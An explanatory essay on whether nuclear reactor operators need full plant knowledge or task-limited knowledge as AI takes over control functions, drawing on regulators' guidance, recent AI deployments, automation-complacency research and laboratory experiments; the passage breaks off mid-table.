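# How much reactor operators need to know when AI takes over control functions

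## What reactor operators do and what AI does in nuclear plants today

A nuclear power reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which produces steam to drive a turbine and a generator. Licensed operators run this process from a control room. The regulator has examined them and permitted them to operate the reactor's controls or direct others who do. In the United States, training for the licence covers the physics of the core, the plant's main systems and how they affect one another.

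Machines have done part of the operators' work since the first power stations. Engineers now propose to give more of it to artificial intelligence (AI), including some decisions that people still make. If an AI system performs a control function, should operators still be trained to understand that function and everything connected to it, or only the tasks they still perform themselves? Answering that question requires knowing what a crew does during normal operation and when something goes wrong.

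### The crew and its work

Crews vary between countries and plants. In the US, a station with one running reactor must have at least two senior operators, who hold a higher grade of licence, and two operators on shift. One senior operator, the shift manager, is responsible for the whole station. The other, usually called the control room supervisor, directs the crew. The two operators work at the panels. At most plants, one handles the reactor and its cooling circuit, and the other handles the turbine, feedwater and electrical systems. A shift technical advisor with an engineering background stands back from the controls and checks the crew's interpretation of events. US plants added this post after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Outside the control room, field operators without a reactor licence walk the buildings, read local gauges and turn valves that cannot be operated from the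 panels.

Most American reactors run at full power for eighteen months or two years between refuellings. During this time, the crew watches the panels, keeps the log, answers alarms, tests standby equipment by starting it, and isolates pumps and valves so that maintenance staff can open them. It also makes small corrections to the reactor itself. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, the cooling water contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons. As the fuel is used up, an operator dilutes the boron with a measured amount of pure water, after a colleague has checked the amount. Operators are busier during start-up, when they withdraw the control rods, which also absorb neutrons, in steps. They compare the neutron count with a prediction and stop if the two diverge.

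A transient is a departure from the steady state. One example is the loss of one of the two main feedwater pumps in a pressurized water reactor running at full power. The steam generators, the large vessels in which reactor heat boils water for the turbine, then lose water faster than the remaining pump can replace it. The crew has perhaps a minute to respond. The operator on the turbine side cuts the turbine's load so that it draws less steam (at some plants a controller does this first), reactor power comes down to match, and the crew watches the water level. If the load is cut in time, the plant settles at a lower power. Otherwise the water level falls too far and the reactor shuts down automatically. Operators take the first few steps from memory, and the supervisor then uses the procedure for that event to check that they have missed nothing.

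In an emergency, the reactor has usually shut down already, but its fuel still produces heat. Just after shutdown, radioactive decay generates about 6 or 7 percent of full power, or some 200 megawatts in a large reactor, and cooling must continue for a long time afterwards. The crew first confirms that the control rods are in, the turbine has stopped, the safety equipment has electrical power, and emergency cooling is running if conditions call for it. Then the supervisor reads the emergency procedure aloud, one step at a time, and the operators carry out each step and report back. In a common layout, the procedure's left-hand column gives each action and the response the crew should see, and the right-hand column gives what to do if they do not see it.

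After Three Mile Island, the industry rewrote these emergency procedures around symptoms instead of causes. The crew checks whether the nuclear reaction has stopped, whether water covers the core, whether the heat has somewhere to go and whether the containment building is intact. It can restore whichever of these is failing before it knows which pipe has broken. The procedures therefore already contain much of the plant knowledge that operators would otherwise have to remember. The crew still has to choose the right procedure, notice when an instrument is wrong, and recognise when the plant is in a state that the procedure's writers did not foresee.

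### What has long been automatic

The reactor protection system is the independent equipment that shuts the reactor down when a measured value crosses a set limit. Typically, four separate channels measure the same quantity, such as pressure, and when two of the four readings pass the limit, the system cuts the current that holds up the control rods. In a pressurized water reactor, the rods then drop by their own weight within a few seconds. This shutdown needs no human approval, though operators can also shut the reactor down themselves with a switch. Related circuits start emergency pumps and close the valves in pipes that pass through the containment wall. Designers commonly assume that the crew contributes nothing during the first ten to thirty minutes of an accident.

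Everyday control is largely automatic too. A feedwater controller compares the water level in a steam generator with its target, and the steam going out with the water coming in, then moves a valve to correct any difference. A governor controls the turbine's speed and output. Another controller uses heaters and sprays to keep the pressure in the cooling circuit steady, and at many plants a further controller can move the control rods to hold the coolant's temperature. At steady full power, these controllers make nearly all of the minute-by-minute adjustments.

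People still do most of the work of starting up and shutting down. They also adjust the boron concentration, make deliberate power changes, set valves and pumps, and carry out periodic tests. At older plants, operators often control the feedwater by hand at very low power, where the automatic controller works badly. After the first automatic responses to an accident, the crew does most of what follows. Each of the older controllers follows a fixed rule, so a person who has learned the rule can tell when the controller is not following it.

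### Automation, autonomy and the consequences of failure

Software that has learned from data need not have such a rule. The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC) based their definitions on this difference in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They define automation as a system that acts on a specific task by rules fixed in advance, such as the reactor protection system. They define autonomy as a set of capabilities that lets a system respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. In a system with AI-enabled autonomy, learned components supply those capabilities, and the system governs itself to some degree and can compensate for failures without outside help. Engineers can also build an autonomous system without AI, and much AI only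 advises people.

The regulators then sort AI systems into four regions of a chart, based on how much autonomy a system has and how significant its failure would be.

| | People decide, with help from AI | AI decides; people supervise or hardly intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has minimal or no effect on safety or security** | Region one: developers may have more freedom in deployment | Region two: people may have less time to correct a fault, and the AI needs regular upkeep |
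| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: people can check the output before acting on it. Example: tools for designing or maintaining safety systems | Region four: people may be unable to check the output in time. Example: AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |

AI used for design and AI used for control differ in how much time people have to check the output. When an AI tool helps an engineer design a safety system, the engineer can check its output without time pressure, and the regulators ask for a robust check because a hidden error could still do harm later. When AI runs a control or protection algorithm, a person might be able to check the output, but not soon enough to make a difference. Either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must catch its failures.

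Systems in the upper row can also affect safety. The regulators give the hypothetical example of an AI system that reads maintenance data from the turbine plant and recommends dropping certain jobs. The system has no connection to the reactor, but less maintenance may mean more unexpected turbine shutdowns. A turbine shutdown can shut down the reactor, and every such event places a demand on safety systems that engineers would rather not use unnecessarily.

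As the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out, operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment and easily see when a circuit misbehaves, but many AI systems give users little information about how inputs led to an output. The regulators also knew of no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail. They suggested surrounding the AI with conventional systems that limit its inputs and outputs, so that trust rests on the whole arrangement and not on the AI alone. They offered these ideas as principles to consider, not as requirements, and left open how much a person working with the system should know about it.

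### AI in the American fleet

Most of the AI now in commercial use at nuclear plants seems to belong in region one. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes at length an October 2026 report in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted. According to the magazine, the language models from the two suppliers it described, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations" and are used for paperwork.

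Atomic Canyon (2026) announced in August that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, NIVA, was available across the North American fleet. The company developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. NIVA answers questions in plain language and cites the source records. It also searches reports of past events at other plants by meaning as well as by keyword. A troubleshooting function, due to be piloted later in 2026, will guide users through technical questions and so may come closer to the diagnostic work of plant staff. The company's founder, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios that NIVA was meant to help workers do more, never to replace them (*The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026).

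NIVA has a forerunner at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In November 2024, Atomic Canyon announced the installation of a document-search product there. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes it as reportedly the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. Workers at Diablo Canyon have millions of pages of regulatory documents to search, and the goal was to cut retrieval time from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*.

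AI can also sort condition reports, which plants write for every problem anybody notices, from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe. Experienced staff normally read them all and decide which matter. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* put the cost of this sorting at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and described a tool from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, that reads and sorts the reports. A sorting error could lead staff to deal with trivial problems before a real fault, much as in the regulators' turbine example.

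At least one tool deals more directly with the reactor core. Blue Wave AI Labs, with the utilities Constellation and Southern Nuclear, won an international award for software that forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors, as Nuclear News reported in *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*. Thermal limits cap the heat that the fuel may give off, so a forecast of them directly affects how people plan the reactor's power. A bad forecast would matter more than a bad search result, although the software does not move control rods.

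### The PUR-1 demonstration

*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) traces research on learned controllers back to at least the 1990s, from neural networks and fuzzy logic to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Several studies found that such controllers followed power changes better than conventional ones with fixed settings. But researchers mostly trained each controller for one plant, with little evidence that it would work on another, and they tended to judge it by its error on a single run rather than its reliability over many different runs.

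A team from Idaho National Laboratory, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Purdue University has applied the idea to a working reactor. Purdue uses the reactor, PUR-1 in Indiana, mainly for teaching and as a radiation source for research. It has sixteen fuel elements and three control rods, is cooled by natural circulation of water, and was the first US reactor licensed for fully digital instruments and controls, according to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026). Its power is on the order of ten kilowatts, about 300,000 times less than the heat output of a large commercial reactor.

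Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), a news release of 13 July, describes how a team used software to move an auxiliary control rod in a reactor in Indiana, to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady. The reactor was linked to the laboratory's high-performance computers in Idaho and a commercial cloud service in Virginia. The software used a digital twin, a computer model that follows the state of the real reactor, to calculate how the rod should move, then sent the instructions. The laboratory did not report using the software to start up the reactor, make a large change in power or respond to a fault.

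The team began with a digital control loop, a form of remote automation that did not require AI. It then added a reinforcement learning model, running in software that simulates the reactor's physics, to make the loop more autonomous. Only this second stage could count as AI-enabled autonomy in the regulators' sense, and the published account does not establish that the model was ever exposed to a situation its designers had not anticipated. The laboratory announced the work as a first without qualification, while *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) called it a first in the United States.

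The laboratory reported that nobody on site moved a control rod by hand during the adjustments, but it did not report who was at the console. US rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running, including research reactors, so presumably one was there and could have intervened.

PUR-1 kept its own safety controls throughout, and they could override anything the remote system did. Purdue University's plans for the digital controls listed three automatic shutdowns on high power and a fourth on power changing too fast, with a separate controller to check that the safety channels were working. *Designing a Digital Control System* (Ray, 2016) includes among its basic criteria that the control rods go from fully out to fully in within one second of a shutdown signal from either the operator or the protection system. The experiment therefore followed the architecture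 that the regulators recommend, in which conventional equipment limits what the learned component can do. A result from PUR-1 transfers poorly to the question of operator knowledge, because the consequences of a mistake were small by design and nobody was measuring what the people in the room understood.

Remote control is of interest because many of the small reactors now under development would share a control centre some distance away, as Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* explains. Operators in such a centre could not check a gauge reading by looking into the next room.

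### Prometheus and the larger ambitions

The boldest American plan is Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory under the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme for applying AI to science. In January 2026 the laboratory's director, John Wagner, told a House hearing that Prometheus would demonstrate a reactor "designed, analyzed, manufactured, and operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention", according to the trade magazine POWER. If that happened, AI would be doing the operators' central work. A year earlier, *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (Nuclear News, 2025) cited a researcher named Zhao as saying that the industry was not going to let AI "take control" of reactors.

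Later descriptions give the AI less autonomy. When Idaho National Laboratory (2026) announced a partnership with the chip company NVIDIA in February, it described workflows that keep a human in the loop and aimed to at least double the speed of deployment and cut operating costs by more than half. By October 2026 the project's page, Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus*, described the role of AI in "autonomous operations" as monitoring, detecting anomalies and recommending actions while people keep oversight. The regulators' chart puts systems that recommend actions in the left-hand column and systems that operate the reactor in the right-hand one. It is hard to tell whether the laboratory has narrowed its aim or chosen different words for different audiences. Prometheus is still in development. The team has built and validated a prototype of the software platform and plans the first deployment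 of the production version by March 2027.

China also has plans of this kind. Zaremba (2026) reports in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* that in July 2026 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a five-layer AI system that would control reactors from design to decommissioning.

No commercial power reactor appears to be under AI control as of October 2026. The evidence is strongest for the United States, where *IEEE Spectrum* found that the new language models were far removed from plant operations, and weaker elsewhere. So there is no record of licensed crews working for years with an AI that runs part of their plant. Most of the evidence on what such crews would need to know comes from older automation or from other fields, such as aviation and medicine.

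Operators could keep full plant knowledge, which means understanding the reactor's physics, all its main systems and how those systems interact, whether or not they act on them. Or they could have task-limited knowledge, which means understanding only the functions they perform or supervise, the AI's part in those functions, and when to stop or hand over.

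## Why automation might weaken operators, and the case for each kind of training

The argument that automation weakens the people who supervise it dates from the early 1980s, when computers were taking over control in process plants and airliners. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the argument its standard form in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She reasoned from earlier studies of process operators and pilots and ran no experiments, so the paper proposes a mechanism but does not measure the size of the effect.

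### What automation leaves for people to do

Designers who think operators are slow and unreliable will automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. In practice, operators watch the automatic system and take over or call someone more experienced when it fails.

Operators need manual skill to take over from automation. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and have it settle quickly, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the process swing around its target. Fine timing fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner again. If the process swings after he takes over, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own adjustments were wrong. He usually has to take over because something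 is wrong with the plant, so he needs more skill than usual after his own has faded.

Automation also weakens operators' ability to diagnose problems. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and Bainbridge argued that knowledge of a process develops only through using it and seeing the results. Operators would retain little from classroom theory without practical exercises. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. At plants under manual control, operators might come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must suddenly take over from a machine has had no time to do this.

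Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they look acceptable. It is unclear how reliable that judgement is if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

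Bainbridge argues that automation can weaken operators in three ways. They do not watch a machine that usually works, they lose skills they once practised, or they never acquire the knowledge at all. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper without new data, extends the point to current AI. It argues that people who hand a task to an AI agent from the start may never develop the basic skills for it, although taking over from a failed system requires solid knowledge of the field. Task-limited training would deliberately cause the third problem for every function outside the operator's own tasks, so its defenders have to show that the missing knowledge would not have helped.

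As remedies, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, where that was impractical, practice on a simulator. Trainers cannot simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted them to teach general problem-solving strategies for extreme situations rather than set responses. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely requires human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

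A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose operators carry out a control task by hand once a week, and six crews share the shifts equally, so each crew does the task about nine times a year. The plant then automates the task, and the automation fails once every five years on average. The crew on shift has to take over, so each crew faces a real failure about once in 5 × 6 = 30 years. In 30 years of manual control, it would have done the task about 260 times. If failures come at random, an operator who works for 25 years has roughly a 43 percent chance of never facing one.

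If the automation fails only once in twenty years, the interval for each crew grows to 120 years, longer than any career. In the original example, one simulator session a year would give a crew 30 rehearsals for every real failure. Almost all its practice would come from training, and the crew would be good at whatever the trainers had chosen to rehearse. If the plant automated twenty tasks like the one in that example, each crew would meet a failure about every eighteen months, but rarely the same one twice. That crew might benefit more from being able to work out unfamiliar problems than from being fluent in any single task.

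### Skills, rules and knowledge

The usual terms for this difference come from *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), by Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, learned from experience or read from a procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person then has to state the goal, use a mental model of the system to predict what different actions would do, and choose among them.

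Rasmussen illustrated all three with one flowmeter. An operator who holds the flow steady by following the needle and correcting any deviation is using skill. An operator who recalibrates the meter because it shows a certain reading with the valve closed is following a rule. If the reading is still wrong after recalibration, that rule no longer helps, and the operator must use knowledge of the system to treat the reading as evidence about the pipe and consider, for example, whether there is a leak.

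People find it hard to move from following rules to reasoning about causes. Rasmussen quoted two operators who testified to Congress after Three Mile Island, both of whom had relied on procedures. One had interpreted a high water-level reading by the emergency procedure, which was written for the accidents that the designers expected. The other said the crew kept searching for the right procedure, but "It has not been written".

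Engineers can most easily automate work whose rules they can write down, so conventional automation tends to take over skill- and rule-based tasks and leave people the knowledge-based ones. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly here, because operators must reason about a process they no longer control themselves. AI that can handle some unprogrammed situations would leave people only those that neither it nor conventional automation could handle. But the symptom-based emergency procedures introduced after Three Mile Island have turned some diagnosis back into rule-following. How much knowledge-based work remains is an empirical question that is hard to answer, since Rasmussen considered behaviour in unfamiliar situations the most difficult kind to model.

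### Why people stop checking

Skill and knowledge do not help operators who are not monitoring the automation. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, and automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of examining the evidence oneself. The paper attributed both to how people allocate attention. Complacency appears when people have to do manual tasks while monitoring an automated one, because they attend to the work that will not get done otherwise. Since the automation usually performs well, nothing bad follows, and people check it even less.

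On this account, even a careful, well-informed operator can become complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts too, and neither training nor instructions had prevented it. If that holds in control rooms, full knowledge of the plant will not be enough to keep operators attentive.

In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton argued instead that people's capacity for attention shrinks when they have little to do, so an underloaded operator has less attention available when trouble starts. The two explanations lead to different advice. If competing tasks draw attention away, relieving operators of other duties should help them monitor, but if light work shrinks attention, doing so could make them worse at monitoring, particularly during long runs at steady full power.

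An operator may also have a reason not to check. In another invented example, an AI aid recommends control settings and is wrong once in 10,000 recommendations. Checking a recommendation takes three minutes, costs $6 in effort and delayed work, and catches 80 percent of errors. An uncaught error costs the plant $2 million on average, so each check saves the plant an expected 0.0001 × 0.8 × $2,000,000 = $160, far more than $6. But if the operator's own loss from an uncaught error, through blame and retraining, amounts to $50,000, the check is worth only 0.0001 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $4 to the operator, less than the $6 it costs.

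Experience will not correct this judgement quickly. At 500 recommendations a year, the operator would meet an error about once in 20 years.

A more accurate aid can make the plant worse off. When the aid is wrong once in 5,000 recommendations, a check is worth $8 to the operator, who makes it, and one error gets through per 25,000 recommendations. If the supplier halves the aid's error rate, a check is worth only $4, so the operator stops checking and one error gets through per 10,000. Real operators do not make this calculation, and many would check anyway, out of professional pride or because a rule requires it. But urging operators to check does not change the figures. A plant could change them by making checks quicker, planting known errors for operators to find, or rewarding operators for checking.

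### A model of how much skill an organisation keeps

Organisations face a similar choice about how much skill to maintain. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, September 2026) analyses this choice with a mathematical model. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They define verification capacity as people's ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker that normally helps them.

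Their model has three sources of evidence about an error: B, what people without special training would notice; K, what trained human expertise adds; and G, what the automated checker adds. The sources are independent, so their contributions add up. In the worked illustration people raise false alarms 5 percent of the time, and the chance of detecting an error is

Φ(√(B + K + G) − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. When the checker is out of action, G is zero. Expertise shrinks by 15 percent in each period unless practice or training replaces it, and new training counts only from the next period. Practice is costly because people work more slowly than the machine. The organisation foresees all of this and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its costs plus the expected harm from missed errors.

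Gan and Gan's main result is that a better checker can leave people less able to manage without it. Once the checker supplies most of the evidence, additional human expertise prevents fewer errors, so the organisation pays for less of it. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker.

| Automated checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Expertise kept (K) | Errors detected, checker working | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
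|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The bottom row follows from the formula. B is 0.25 and the best checker adds 16, so the square root is 4.09 with the checker and 0.85 without it. These results come from chosen parameters and are not measured failure rates. Nobody in the simulation is careless, and the best checker still gives the lowest expected cost. The gap at the start of an outage closes quickly because the organisation begins retraining at once. An organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm from its errors keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, it detects 23 percent of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 50 percent for an organisation that bears all the harm.

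Gan and Gan also calculated how much skill staff need before an outage. Suppose the job requires a capability of 1, people lose 10 percent of their capability per period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Staff who start at 1 fall to 0.73 by the fourth decision. Training that begins after the failure would take effect too late to help, so they must start at 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37. A fixed minimum standard would secure this reserve of skill. In the simulation, requiring staff to detect half of all errors during any outage adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 percent with the best one.

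The main result depends on the checker and the human being substitutes. It may fail for tools that make expertise more valuable because experts get more out of them. In this model, the checker and the human are substitutes at every level of evidence when the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3 percent. Under stricter limits on false alarms, the main result still holds if the working checker and untrained people together would detect at least half of the errors.

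More important for a control room, the model assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed, so it counts a silent failure only after somebody has recognised it. The model also leaves out automation bias, awareness of the plant's current state and coordination within a crew. It supports regular practice of whatever people must be able to do alone, and Gan and Gan allow that simulations may replace routine work for this purpose. But the model does not settle how broad an operator's knowledge should be, because K measures skill at detecting one specified kind of error, and a plant could accept its conclusions and still train operators narrowly.

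### The case for full plant knowledge

A reactor's systems share water, heat and electricity, so a fault in one may show up in another. Suppose a steam generator tube leaks water from the reactor's cooling circuit into the boiler side. The water level there begins to rise, so the automatic feedwater control reduces the incoming flow to keep the level on target. An operator who knows only the feedwater function sees a normal level, but one who knows the whole plant can notice that less feedwater is going in than steam is coming out, that the reactor circuit is losing water and that the steam is radioactive. Bainbridge warned more generally that automatic control can camouflage a failure by correcting for it until the trend is out of control.

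The argument for full plant knowledge is that operators may face combinations of events that nobody foresaw, unlike leaking tubes, for which engineers provided radiation alarms and a procedure. Trainers could safely design a narrower course only if they knew in advance which systems would matter in an accident, and they cannot know this for an unforeseen one. Bainbridge similarly argued that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so plants rely on operators to fill the gaps. She found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then count on them for intelligence.

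Operators may also need full knowledge to judge an AI system's advice. An operator who could not have worked out an answer has little basis for rejecting one. Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that they can follow. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees cannot find where the disagreement begins. Many learned systems do not meet that condition, as the Canadian, British and American regulators noted. In the example of the $6 check, suppose an operator without wider knowledge catches 10 percent of the aid's errors instead of 80 percent. The value of a check then drops from $160 to $20 for the plant, and to 50 cents for the operator.

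People can judge advice by its results even when they could not have produced it themselves. A patient can tell that a medicine has worked without knowing any pharmacology, and an operator can see that a water level has stopped falling without knowing why. But this works only if the result appears before serious harm occurs and the action can be reversed. The case for full knowledge is therefore strongest where operators must accept or refuse advice before they can see its effects.

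If this position is right, crews with full knowledge and crews with task-limited knowledge should perform about equally on faults that both have practised. The crews with full knowledge should do better on unfamiliar faults that cross system boundaries, and they should reject more of an AI's wrong advice without rejecting more of its good advice. An advantage on every task would be weaker evidence, since it could result from more hours of training or more capable trainees.

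### The case for task-limited knowledge

Bainbridge's premises about memory also support the opposite conclusion. If people forget knowledge they do not use, and never properly learn classroom theory without practice, then operators will have forgotten much of a full course by the time they need it. A crew with 40 hours of simulator time a year, for example, could spend two hours on each of twenty subjects or four hours on each of ten. If those ten cover the functions the crew performs or supervises, including how the AI fails and how to take over from it, the narrower course may produce a safer crew.

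Operators' knowledge also helps only when they have time to use it. Bainbridge gave the pressurized water reactor as an example of a process in which some failures develop within seconds. She wrote that such processes need reliable automatic protection, and that plants should not be built without it if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Some newer reactors are designed to stay safe for much longer periods without operator action, so their safety cases rely less on the crew and gaps in the crew's knowledge can matter less.

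Good displays could make up for some of what operators do not remember. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen proposed interfaces that support all three kinds of behaviour without forcing people to think at a higher level than the task demands. A screen that plots water entering a steam generator against steam leaving it would show the mismatch caused by the leaking tube, even to an operator who had never been taught to look for it. Bainbridge had doubts about this approach because an operator who takes in information without effort may learn little about the process behind it, and the screen may be unavailable in an emergency.

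For operators with task-limited training, the difficulty is knowing when to stop or hand over, because the signs that a situation has moved outside the task may be in systems the training left out. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but for many reactors shutdown is only a partial answer, because the fuel still needs cooling after the control rods have dropped. Task-limited knowledge is most defensible where equipment can cool the fuel without the crew, and where the conditions for handing over are measurements that can trigger an alarm.

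If this position is right, narrowly trained operators should match or beat fully trained ones on the tasks both groups perform, and should remember those tasks longer because they practise them more often. Any advantage of full training on unfamiliar faults should shrink within months unless operators keep using the wider knowledge. The argument from memory would be much weaker if fully trained crews still handled such faults better a year or two after their last practice.

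### Full knowledge in the crew or on call

A crew could divide full knowledge of the plant among its members instead of requiring every operator to know everything. One person could be expert in the reactor, another in the turbine plant and a third in the AI system. Each would then have less to remember and could practise it more. American plants already use a version of this with the shift technical advisor.

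Experts on call could cover several plants, so they would deal with failures more often than a single crew does. In the invented figures from the first example, one crew meets a failure of the automated task once in 30 years. Ten such plants together have two failures a year, so four experts sharing the calls would each handle one about every two years. A remote centre that serves many small reactors could give its specialists more real experience than any single-site crew would get.

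But specialists' knowledge and skills can fade too. Bainbridge pointed out that a supervisor who waits to be called will be no more able to take over than the operator, unless the supervisor has been reviewing the relevant knowledge and practising the crucial skills. An expert who joins in the middle of an event also lacks the picture of current conditions that manual operators used to build up before a shift. Gan and Gan's reserve calculation also applies, because the people in the control room must be capable enough to manage until the expert can contribute. They must also call the expert in the first place, and they have no reason to do so if they are all watching a level that the automation is holding on target.

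Experts in the room and experts on call should therefore produce different results. A crew with one fully trained member should do about as well as a fully trained crew, if its members talk to each other and the trained member is not busy with another task. Experts on call should help with slow problems that the crew has already recognised as abnormal, but add little in the first minutes of a fast event or when the automation has failed silently. If a crew's performance on unfamiliar faults fell sharply whenever its one expert was absent or mistaken, that would be a reason to train more than one member on the whole plant.

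## Laboratory experiments on failing to check automated aids

Accident investigators can rarely establish which readings an operator looked at before accepting a wrong indication. In a laboratory, a computer can record every reading a person calls up, and the researcher decides when the automated aid will be wrong. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology took this approach in a series of experiments in which people supervised a simplified computer simulation of an industrial process.

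### The AutoCAMS task

The task, AutoCAMS, simulates the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits, normally without human help. Occasionally a valve sticks or leaks, or a sensor gives false readings. An alarm then turns red and a clock starts. The participant has to work out which part has failed and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the participant orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and manual control continues until they find the right one.

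In most of the experiments, an automated aid displays a diagnosis along with the alarm. The participant can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent trends. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer can record which readings the participant consulted. Two readings are enough to confirm a simple fault, but for the hardest faults the participant must also change a setting and see how the system responds. Meanwhile, the participant must log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random. These extra duties matter because, according to the attention account of complacency, people neglect an automated task when other work competes with it.

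Complacency is hard to measure by counting missed errors, because a person who never checks the aid makes no mistakes while it is right. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, credit a better measure to an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008). The researchers determined in advance which readings each diagnosis requires, then calculated what share of them a participant had looked at before ordering a repair. A participant who opens three of the four required readings scores 75 percent, whether or not the aid was right.

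### Practice with an aid that fails

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used the measure to test a form of training. Some of their 24 participants practised with an aid that sometimes failed, and the others with one that never did. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 percent of all participants followed it. According to Manzey and colleagues, most of those who did had not made the necessary checks. People who had seen the aid fail during practice checked more than those who had not, but they were still somewhat complacent.

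The benefit was narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students, later excluding one for ignoring instructions. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half the students but failed to report two of the ten faults for the other half, who had to notice those faults themselves. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and dealt with 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

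While the aid reported nothing wrong, students who had experienced silent failures looked at about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for students who had only received a warning. At the first missed alarm, 18 percent of the students who had experienced failures did not notice the fault in time, compared with 80 percent of the warned students. At the second missed alarm, the rates were almost the same (18 and 22 percent), because by then the warned students had also seen the aid fail.

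None of this helped the students catch the wrong diagnosis. Both groups checked about 60 percent of the relevant readings, and 74 percent of the students, split almost equally between the groups, ordered the wrong repair that the aid recommended. Bahner and colleagues recount that the same laboratory had found the reverse in 2006. Practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch more closely while the aid reported nothing. People apparently learn which function of a machine is unreliable and keep trusting its other functions.

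A plant that adopted this kind of training would therefore have to rehearse failures of each function separately. This is feasible for an aid with two functions and a few ways to fail, but harder for a learned system whose failures nobody can list in advance.

### How much the aid does

Manzey and colleagues tested whether the degree of automation matters, meaning how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, the machine does. In one session, they taught 56 engineering students to identify and manage every possible fault without an aid. All the students passed a test on the procedures. On another day, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout, and each of the others received a different aid.

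The students worked through five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. The groups given an aid could use it only in the second, third and fourth blocks. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then gave a wrong diagnosis for one more at the end of the fourth block.

| What the aid did | Average time to correct diagnosis | Time oxygen was out of range during faults | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | Manual control of oxygen afterwards, compared with the first block |
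|---|---|---|---|---|
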